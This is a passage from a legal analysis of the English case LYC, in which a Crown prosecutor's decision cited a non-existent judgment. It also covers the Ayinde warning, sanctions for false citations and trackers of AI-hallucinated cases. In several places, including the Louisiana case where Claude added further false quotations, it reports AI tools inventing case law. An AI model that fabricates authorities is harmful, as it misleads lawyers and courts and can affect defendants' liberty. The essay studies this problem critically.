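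The dead boy's mother argued that the prosecutor had given too much weight to the suspect's future. The judges replied that the weight of each factor was for the prosecutor to decide, according to the podcast Baines (2022), in *Joseph v DPP [2022] EWHC (Admin)*. They described their approach as a "very strict self-denying ordinance" and noted that three other prosecutors had reached the same conclusion. Red Lion Chambers reports that they also rejected the idea that one set of CPS guidance could override the others, calling it "anathema" to this kind of decision.

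The judges' restraint kept a child out of court in *Joseph*, but in *LYC* it worked against a child who said the CPS had given his circumstances too little weight.

*L v DPP* [2013] EWHC 1752 (Admin) concerned the Victims' Right to Review scheme, under which a victim can ask the CPS to reconsider a decision not to prosecute. Sir John Thomas said that a later court challenge would have a "very small" prospect of success if the review had been "careful and thorough". The CPS could make a similar argument about *LYC*, since a Chief Crown Prosecutor had confirmed the decision, but the strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly the prosecutor examined the case.

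Challenges by people facing trial do particularly badly. In 2015 the High Court rejected a challenge by a man whom the CPS had decided to prosecute for rape after first deciding not to. It was "not remotely arguable" that the new decision was irrational, according to Counsel's *S v Crown Prosecution Service; S v Oxford Magistrates Court*. The High Court's 2008 case *Tolhurst v Director of Public Prosecutions* also concerned a decision to continue a prosecution for a sexual offence against a child. That claimant lost too, but his age was a weaker argument than in *LYC* because he had been within three months of his 18th birthday.

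A defendant is also normally expected to make these arguments in the criminal court. CPS guidance quotes the Lord Chief Justice as saying in 2012 that there can be "very few occasions indeed" when a judge should give a defendant permission for judicial review, because the criminal court can deal with the complaint. The guidance adds that it could be "enormously disruptive" if defendants could halt their trials for a High Court claim. This was not an obstacle in the 2011 case because the younger sisters had also sued. As alleged victims, they had no say in the criminal court, and Munby left open what he would have done if the defendant had been the only claimant.

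The child in *LYC* was the defendant and the only claimant. Holgate and Wall could perhaps have refused permission on every ground and left the arguments to the youth court, but they considered two grounds in full. The press accounts do not include their reasons.

The fifth ground, about *R v J*, failed because the judges thought the principles were sound, not because they deferred to prosecutors. Judges defer to prosecutors on how to weigh the factors, but they decide questions of law for themselves, as they did in *Torpey*, and this ground raised a question of law.

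### Errors that make no difference

Even if the judges had found one of the principles wrong, the child would not automatically have won. Judges have long been able to refuse a remedy where the public body would inevitably have made the same decision without its error. In 2015 Parliament made things harder for claimants by adding section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981, which requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the conduct complained of. The court can make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest, and a similar rule applies at the permission stage.

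The judges asked whether *R v J* mattered "for the outcome of the claimant's challenge", and they answered by looking for an error of law. They found none, so they did not need to consider whether to withhold a remedy. The published accounts do not mention section 31(2A), and the reasoning they quote does not depend on it. Under that section, the judges would have asked whether the CPS would have continued the prosecution anyway.

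No quoted passage contains a finding that the prosecutor would have made the same decision without *R v J*, though reports that the error "did not affect the outcome" can easily give that impression. The prosecutor probably would have done so, since the judges saw nothing wrong with the principles. The CPS also kept defending the decision after everyone knew the case was fictitious, but that is weaker evidence, because a public body in a lawsuit has a reason to say that its mistake made no difference.

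### The same false case, cited for a right rule and a wrong one

Suppose a prosecutor is deciding whether to continue a case against an 11-year-old. There is enough evidence, and a psychologist has advised that a trial would seriously harm the child. The table shows four entries the prosecutor might record and how a court following the *LYC* reasoning would probably respond to each.

| Case cited | Rule it is cited for | Part the rule played | Likely result |
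|---|---|---|---|
| *R v J* (fictitious) | The prosecution need not prove that a child of 10 or over knew the act was seriously wrong | The prosecutor did not look for such proof | The decision stands, because the rule is correct |
| *R v J* (fictitious) | If the offence is grave, the prosecutor need not consider the child's welfare | The prosecutor found the factors evenly balanced, then disregarded the psychologist | The court quashes the decision |
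| *R v J* (fictitious) | The same wrong rule | The prosecutor considered the child's welfare anyway and found a strong case for prosecuting | There is an error, but the court probably refuses a remedy under section 31(2A) |
| *R v JTB* (real) | The same wrong rule | The prosecutor found the factors evenly balanced, then disregarded the psychologist | The court quashes the decision |

In the second version, the rule contradicts the Code, which requires prosecutors to consider a child suspect's welfare. Without the rule, the prosecutor would have had to weigh the psychologist's advice and might well have stopped the case. Section 31(2A) would not save the decision, because the court could not conclude that the same result was highly likely. The CPS would have to decide again, and could still choose to prosecute after considering the advice.

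Replacing the fictitious case with a real one, as in the last version, does not change the outcome. The court quashes the decision because the rule is wrong, regardless of who is said to have laid it down.

A false citation can still make a wrong rule more dangerous, because a prosecutor who believes that the Court of Appeal laid down the rule in 2024 has little reason to question it, and neither does the supervisor who reads the record. The judges catch the wrong rule when they apply their test, but only if the case reaches the High Court, and most decisions to prosecute never do.

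### Carelessness and candour

The case against the judges' approach starts with why they defer to prosecutors. In a 2009 case quoted in the CPS guidance, the High Court said that this deference assumes a prosecutor has "properly informed himself" and asked the right questions. Sir John Thomas's remark in *L v DPP* was likewise about careful and thorough reviews. In *Torpey*, the prosecutor had left important evidence out of his reasons, and the judges counted his lack of "care, thoroughness and detail" against his decision.

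One objection to this reasoning is that the false citation is evidence about the quality of the whole decision, so the judges were wrong to treat it only as a question about legal principles. The prosecutor cited a non-existent judgment three times, so she cannot have read it. If she did not check the law, she may also have been careless with the reports on the child, and a court has less reason to trust her judgement on how much weight they deserved. It is also reasonable to expect more care than usual when a decision concerns a child facing a very serious charge.

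This argument has limits. A lawyer who is careless about references can still handle evidence carefully, and the judges in *Torpey* found particular gaps in the reasoning itself, rather than inferring them from a mistake elsewhere in the document. In *LYC* the judges examined the two arguable grounds in full. If these grounds were about how the prosecutor had treated the reports, as seems likely, the judges looked directly for the harm that carelessness might have done and did not find it. The press accounts do not reveal whether the false citation led them to look more closely.

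The second complaint is about the duty of candour that a public body owes the court when its decision is under judicial review. The CPS accepts that it has this duty and can meet it by explaining "the full facts and reasoning" behind the decision and disclosing any relevant documents.

This does not always mean handing over the original record. Under the same guidance, documents are usually unnecessary if the CPS gives enough information about the basis for its decision. In the 2015 rape case, Sir Brian Leveson refused to order further disclosure because the decision-maker had already given evidence of her reasons. The child's lawyers might never have heard of *R v J* if the CPS had sent them an accurate summary of the principles without the citations. A CPS lawyer who knew about the error would probably still have had to reveal it, since it was part of the reasoning, but a lawyer who had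 not checked the citation would not have known about the error.

In *LYC* the record arrived less than two weeks before the hearing. The CPS was late in the 2011 case too. The claimants received the prosecutor's decision letter seven months after she wrote it. They received the senior review the day after the hearing, when the CPS official handling the claim discovered that it existed and disclosed it. In both cases the child's lawyers had to draft their claim without seeing the reasons they were challenging, though two cases are not enough to establish a habit.

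If the judges meant that the explanation in the prosecutor's witness statement was "unsatisfactory", they were criticising evidence that should have been full and frank. Judges can respond to a lack of candour by ordering more disclosure, drawing inferences against the public body or making it pay costs. The press accounts do not report that Holgate and Wall did any of these things, or that they found a breach of the duty of candour.

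The reply to both complaints is that judicial review exists to correct unlawful decisions, while employers and professional regulators are responsible for punishing or retraining careless lawyers. If the court had quashed a lawful decision just to show disapproval, the case would have gone back to the CPS, which could have reached the same conclusion with a correct citation. The trial was eight days away, and in July MacDonald had stressed that the children involved needed the proceedings to stay on schedule. A delay would have affected them, including the alleged victim, who had no part in the error.

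This is a good answer on the remedy, because it is hard to see what the child would have gained from a second decision on the same principles. It is less convincing on candour, because the judges could have dismissed the claim and still asked the CPS for a written account of where *R v J* came from, like the one Sweeting received in *Tobosaru*.

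## What lawyers risk, and whether the warnings have worked

On 6 June 2025, nearly seventeen months before the *LYC* judgment, the High Court warned English lawyers what could happen to them if they cited cases that do not exist. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson gave the warning in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) under the *Hamid* jurisdiction, the court's power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe it.

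### The duty to check

Crown prosecutors are normally barristers or solicitors, so one of two professional codes applies to them. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court or anyone else. Solicitors must not mislead a court or anyone else, even by leaving something out, and must not waste the court's time. Solicitors also remain accountable for work others do on their behalf.

Sharp and Johnson held that lawyers who research the law with AI must check its output against an authoritative source "before using it in the course of their professional work", for example to advise a client or appear in court. The authoritative sources they listed included the National Archives database, the official law reports and the databases of reputable publishers. They compared the duty to a lawyer's existing responsibility for information found through an internet search.

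This duty seems to cover the *LYC* prosecutor even if AI played no part in her error, because the CPS blamed internet research. The phrase "professional work" is also broad enough to include a decision record that no judge was expected to read.

### The two cases behind the warning

The first case concerned a man who wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. One of them had the neutral citation of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to provide accommodation, although the Act uses the word "may".

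The council's solicitor wrote twice to say that the cases could not be found. The barrister drafted a reply, sent by a law centre, that described the errors as "cosmetic". Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and required the matter to go to their regulators.

The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, but on the evening before the *Hamid* hearing she added that she might have searched on Google or Safari and taken account of AI-generated summaries without realising it. The judges had no evidence that the five cases came from such a summary. Still, a published judgment had described the danger of AI search answers more than ten months before the *LYC* prosecutor compiled her record.

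The barrister also argued that the principles were sound and that she had intended to cite other, real authorities. The court heard a comparison with a mislabelled tin that contains the right product. Sharp and Johnson replied that this "entirely misses the point", and that her claim about her intention was not credible if taken literally.

The *LYC* prosecutor similarly explained that she had meant *R v JTB*. Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall did not find this untruthful, and a mistake about one case is easier to believe than a mistake about five. The child's fifth ground failed because the legal principles were sound, although sound principles had not excused the barrister. The rulings are consistent because Sharp and Johnson were judging a lawyer's conduct, while Holgate and Wall were deciding whether a decision was lawful. The *LYC* ruling therefore does not clear the prosecutor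 of a professional failing.

In the second case, a man was suing Qatar National Bank and another company for £89.4 million. Documents from him and his solicitor contained 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist. Many of the others did not support the points made. The client had done the research, partly with AI, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. One of the invented judgments was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was dealing with the application. Sharp and Johnson were satisfied that the solicitor had not known the citations were false, and observed that a deliberate deception of this kind was always going to fail.

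### From criticism to prison

| Response | When a court may use it |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | In any case, though it is unlikely to be enough by itself |
| Wasted costs order, which makes the lawyer pay | The lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused a party unnecessary cost, and an order is just |
| Striking out the case | The conduct abuses the court's process |
| Referral to a regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer places false citations before the court, with or without AI |
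| Contempt proceedings, with up to two years in prison | The lawyer knew that the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true |
| Referral to the police for perverting the course of justice, which carries up to life imprisonment | The lawyer deliberately used false material to interfere with justice |

Carelessness is not enough for contempt or a criminal conviction. The judges mentioned only one English precedent for prison, and it did not involve AI. A barrister served a 12-month sentence for deliberately causing another person to put a fake authority before a court.

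In May 2025 Mr Justice Fordham struck out an appeal over false citations. The appellant, a former solicitor, had cited 25 non-existent cases and had not withdrawn them after his opponent pointed them out. He too had argued that his underlying points were sound.

Sharp and Johnson thought the barrister in *Ayinde* might well have been in contempt. They reasoned that she had either knowingly cited fake cases or used AI and then untruthfully denied it in a witness statement. But they decided not to start proceedings. The facts would have been hard to settle in a short hearing, and there were questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. She was very junior, had already faced public criticism and was under investigation by her regulator. The judges referred her to the regulator again and warned that their leniency was "not a precedent". They also referred the law centre's solicitor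 and the solicitor in the Qatar case to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA).

Sharp and Johnson also said that heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators had to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that lawyers understood their duties, because published guidance had proved insufficient. In future *Hamid* hearings, judges would ask whether these leaders had done so. Sharp and Johnson did not mention the DPP, but the demand applies naturally to someone who leads a national service full of lawyers.

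### Sanctions in 2026

The heaviest English sanction reported in 2026 came on 25 August, when the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck a lawyer off the Register of Foreign Lawyers in *SRA v Kumar*. It was the tribunal's first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings, according to *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026). The lawyer admitted using generative AI, which had introduced non-existent cases into his submissions and correspondence. He used it again after the first errors came to light. Nobody alleged dishonesty. The tribunal also considered an unrelated criminal conviction, but said it would have struck him off for the AI allegation alone.

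*Kumar* shows that a lawyer can lose the right to practise without lying. It is a weaker guide to what happens to someone who makes one mistake, since repeating the mistake must have counted heavily against him.

In another 2026 case, a police officer was taken off frontline duty after asking Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would secure "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep, according to the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales Court Cases* (2026). The Court of Appeal dismissed the offender's application to challenge the four-year sentence. The officer faced consequences even though the error did not change the result, but trying to manipulate a sentence is much worse than failing to look up a case.

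Several other English cases seem to have ended in criticism. Bot Mutiny's summary includes a barrister who relied on an AI-invented ruling in a $21 million dispute between oil companies, and a junior solicitor who quoted a fictitious statute. The judge in the solicitor's case, Mark Mullen, examined the chat logs and found that the chatbot had produced "nonsense". No such inspection of the *LYC* prosecutor's searches has been reported. The summary mentions no referrals in these cases, but it is too short to rule them out.

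American judges more often impose fines. A Louisiana judge, Jerry Edwards Jr., fined a lawyer in 2026 and ordered him to take a course on using AI properly, according to Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*. After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in his first draft, the lawyer asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to correct them and submitted the result. Edwards found seven more false or misrepresented quotations in it. Fines in such cases used to range from about $1,500 to $5,000, but offenders now pay thousands more, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

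A judgment that prints a false citation while criticising its use also gives AI systems another page to copy it from. Lee quotes a tribunal judge who left out the names of suspected fake cases for this reason.

### Why neither CPS case visibly led to a sanction

Sharp and Johnson listed seven factors that judges are likely to consider when choosing a response. Neither CPS judgment is reported to have gone through them, but the known facts can be compared with the list.

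| Factor | *Tobosaru* | *LYC* |
|---|---|---|
| Need to set and enforce standards | Strong, because a public prosecutor cited false authorities to the High Court | Strong, because the decision concerned a child facing a grave charge |
| How the false material reached the court | In written arguments about the law | In a record that was evidence of an earlier decision |
| An immediate, full and truthful explanation | Admission within three days of the first complaint, then a longer account with a mistake in it | Correction eight days after disclosure, in a statement the judges may have found "unsatisfactory" |
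| Steps to limit the damage | Apology, withdrawal of the cases and a review of 78 files | Internal review, with no published details |
| Time and money spent by others | Both sides searched for the cases, and the CPS wrote to the court more than once | The claimant's lawyers drafted an extra ground days before the hearing |
| Effect on the case | None | None |
| Justice at proportionate cost | The appeals could be decided on real authorities | The child's trial was eight days away |

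The false citations did not affect the result in either case, which probably helped the CPS. The apology is a less convincing explanation for the more lenient treatment in *Tobosaru*. The solicitor in the Qatar case also apologised without reservation, had not known that the cases were fake and had reported himself to the SRA, yet Sharp and Johnson still referred him. He had relied on his own client for legal research and filed far more false citations, so harsher treatment was understandable. But a referral is "likely to be appropriate" when a lawyer puts any false citation before the court, and lawyers for the CPS side did so twice in *Tobosaru*.

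A better explanation in *LYC* is that the prosecutor cited *R v J* in an internal record, and nobody asked the judges to accept it as law. Without a finding that she knew the case was fictitious, the judges could not have held her in contempt. They could still have referred her for a possible lack of competence, or asked her regulator to look at the explanation in her witness statement.

Whether the opposing side asks for a sanction may also matter. Haringey's solicitor applied for wasted costs, which brought the barrister's conduct before a judge. The reports of the two CPS cases mention no such application. The child's lawyers were trying to stop a trial and had only a few days between receiving the record and the hearing, so they had little to gain from applying.

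No published account reports a sanction against any lawyer in either case, but there may have been one that was not made public. The CPS can discipline its own staff, and a regulator can start an investigation without announcing it.

### Should prosecutors face a stricter standard?

Prosecutors and private lawyers have the same basic duty to check their authorities. The argument for treating prosecutors more strictly begins with their power, because a prosecutor's false citation can help keep a child on trial, whereas a private lawyer's may lose a case or cost a client money.

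CPS lawyers also have fewer excuses. Sharp and Johnson accepted that the law centre in *Ayinde* was an overstretched charity, but still referred its solicitor. They gave little weight to the barrister's possible lack of access to textbooks and paid databases, because she could have used the National Archives website. The CPS has thousands of staff, so it has little basis for asking for more leniency than the charity received.

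Courts and defendants rely on public bodies to cite real law, and those bodies sometimes show that they have done so. In a 2023 tax appeal, a woman who had cited nine invented tribunal decisions asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were real. The tribunal replied that the authority had supplied a full copy of every judgment. The CPS could give the same answer if prosecutors attached copies of the cases they cite to their decision records.

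False citations are also harder to detect in internal records than in court arguments. If opponents and judges caught half of those in court arguments but only one in twenty of those in internal records, a lawyer weighing the risk would need to face a penalty ten times as large for the internal record to have the same reason to check it. These numbers are invented, and few lawyers think this way about looking up a case, but the example shows why a lenient response to false citations in internal records gives prosecutors very little incentive to check them.

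Much heavier penalties would cause their own problems. A prosecutor who finds a false citation in an old record might keep quiet if admitting it would end their career. A financial penalty on the CPS would come out of public money. Heavier penalties for misusing AI would also not deter a lawyer who does not know that a reference came from AI.

There is a stronger case for holding prosecutors to a stricter standard of explanation. Whenever the CPS discovers that a decision relied on a non-existent case, it could promptly tell the defence and explain to the court in writing where the reference came from. This would take little work, and it would reward the openness that Sharp and Johnson wanted courts to take into account. The regulator could then decide whether the individual lawyer deserved a sanction.

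Other public officials have also avoided penalties. A worldwide database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin includes a federal judge in New Jersey whose opinion contained an invented case and false quotations. After the defendant pointed out the errors, the judge withdrew the opinion in July 2025 without giving a reason and later issued another that did not mention them. The judge explained the errors only later, amid a congressional investigation, and blamed an intern. The database lists no penalty.

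### Rules for civil courts

The main attempt to write new rules in England comes from the Civil Justice Council, which reviews the civil justice system and recommends changes. According to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the council agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group on lawyers' use of AI. In its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the group aimed to gain the benefits of AI while maintaining confidence in the rule of law. Consultation began in February 2026.

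News of the Civil Justice Council's final report on AI use appeared on 30 October 2026, the day after the *LYC* judgment. The report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The main one is for a practice direction, a set of detailed instructions that supplements the court rules. It would bring together the existing requirements on accuracy and checking, and give guidance on sanctions for misuse.

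The working group decided against making lawyers declare that they had used AI for written arguments, or name the tools, because lawyers are already responsible for what they file. The group would require witnesses of fact to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, so that the evidence is in their own words. Expert witnesses would have to disclose AI's contribution in enough detail for the other side to test it. The group also wanted regulators to consider joint guidance and better training, as Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports.

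These are only recommendations. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft the practice direction, and there was no report by early December 2026 that it had. Some judges are already acting without one. In November, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported that a judge had given experts an instruction in line with the proposals.

The proposals would probably not have prevented either CPS error. They cover civil proceedings, while extradition appeals like *Tobosaru* follow the Criminal Procedure Rules. Judicial review comes under the civil rules, but the *LYC* record was not a court document when the prosecutor wrote it.

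The working group's proposals would probably have required the prosecutor to declare that AI had not shaped her October witness statement. They would exempt statements that lawyers sign as legal representatives, but not those they give as witnesses of fact, and she was giving evidence about her own decision. However, a truthful declaration about that statement would not have shown the court where *R v J* came from six months earlier.

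### What the counts say about deterrence

Matthew Lee, the barrister who tracks these cases, knew of only two or three in the UK when he began writing about them on 19 February 2025. His collection had grown to 76 entries by early September 2026. Lee (2026) announced in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it had reached 100 on 28 October, the day before the *LYC* judgment. He had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by then.

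The collection grew by about four entries a month from February 2025 to September 2026, and by about 13 a month over the next eight weeks. Part of the rise could be a backlog, because the dates are when Lee added the cases, which may be some time after the lawyers or litigants made the errors. Readers send him judgments, and he needs time to write them up.

He warns that the collection includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, as well as related false citations. An entry does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved improperly, and the total may be higher than the number of separate judgments. In one of the latest entries, *DPP v Micura*, the head of the CPS was a party, but the title does not show which side was responsible for the suspected error. A few days later the Guardian still counted *LYC* as only the second known CPS case.

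Employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries, the First-tier Tribunal for 21%, the High Court for 17% and the Upper Tribunal for 16%. The UK Intellectual Property Office has 7%, the County Court 5%, the Family Court 3% and Scotland's Sheriff Appeal Court 2%. The Court of Appeal, the Employment Appeal Tribunal, the Sheriff Court, a Scottish tax tribunal and the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal have 1% each.

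The counts have no entries from the Crown Court, the magistrates' courts or the youth courts, which hear nearly all English criminal trials. Lawyers there may make fewer citation errors, since many trials are decided on the facts, but those courts also publish very few written judgments. The counts are therefore least informative about the courts where the CPS does most of its work.

Litigants in person make up 64% of the entries, and lawyers or law-firm teams make up 18%. The remaining 18% are mixed, unclear or in other categories. Lee counts unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves as litigants in person.

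This breakdown matters for judging whether *Ayinde*'s warnings have worked, because they were mainly for lawyers, who risk regulatory action and damage to their careers. Most litigants in person don't face those risks and may never have heard of the case. The total could therefore keep rising even if every lawyer had become more careful. A fairer test would compare lawyers' errors before and after June 2025, but Lee's published percentages do not separate the two periods.

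The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and counted at least 25 court cases in England and Wales affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools in 2026. The Guardian published the figure on 26 November, and Bot Mutiny relayed it. Закон і Бізнес took the figure from the Guardian article, so it adds no independent support. The figure is not directly comparable with Lee's total, which covers the whole UK, includes earlier years and counts suspected cases, while the Bureau also counted problems such as AI-written witness statements.

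Worldwide totals are much larger. A French headline of 1 July 2025, listed on Charlotin's database page, put the total at 160 since 2023. Lee later estimated in Counsel that there were about 800, when his UK collection had at least 31 cases. If the UK's share of the total has not changed, his 100 entries would imply about 2,600 worldwide. That is only a rough guess, because how hard researchers search and how often courts publish vary between countries.

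The number of cases can also rise while the share of AI-using lawyers who file false citations falls. If 1,000 lawyers use AI for research and 1% file a false citation, there are ten cases, but if 4,000 later use it and 0.5% file one, there are 20. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the real rate. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more alert, so they probably catch errors they would have missed in 2023.

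The counts show that the warnings have not stopped false citations, but not how many more there would have been without *Ayinde*. Individual cases are a little more informative about why some warnings fail. The lawyer in *Kumar* used AI again after others had found his errors, so he did not lack warning. If the Guardian is right about the source, the *LYC* prosecutor may not have known that she was reading AI output.

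The CPS's two errors are only limited evidence of whether the warning in *Ayinde* worked. The grounds of opposition in *Tobosaru* were dated three days before that judgment, so it could not have prevented the first false citations. The barrister who repeated them six days later could have known about the judgment, but may not yet have taken it in. The *LYC* prosecutor had more than ten months' notice.

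The CPS could better test whether the warnings have worked by taking a random sample of its own decision records from before and after June 2025, looking up every cited case and comparing the error rates. The sample would include mistakes that no judge or defence lawyer had noticed, which the public counts all leave out.
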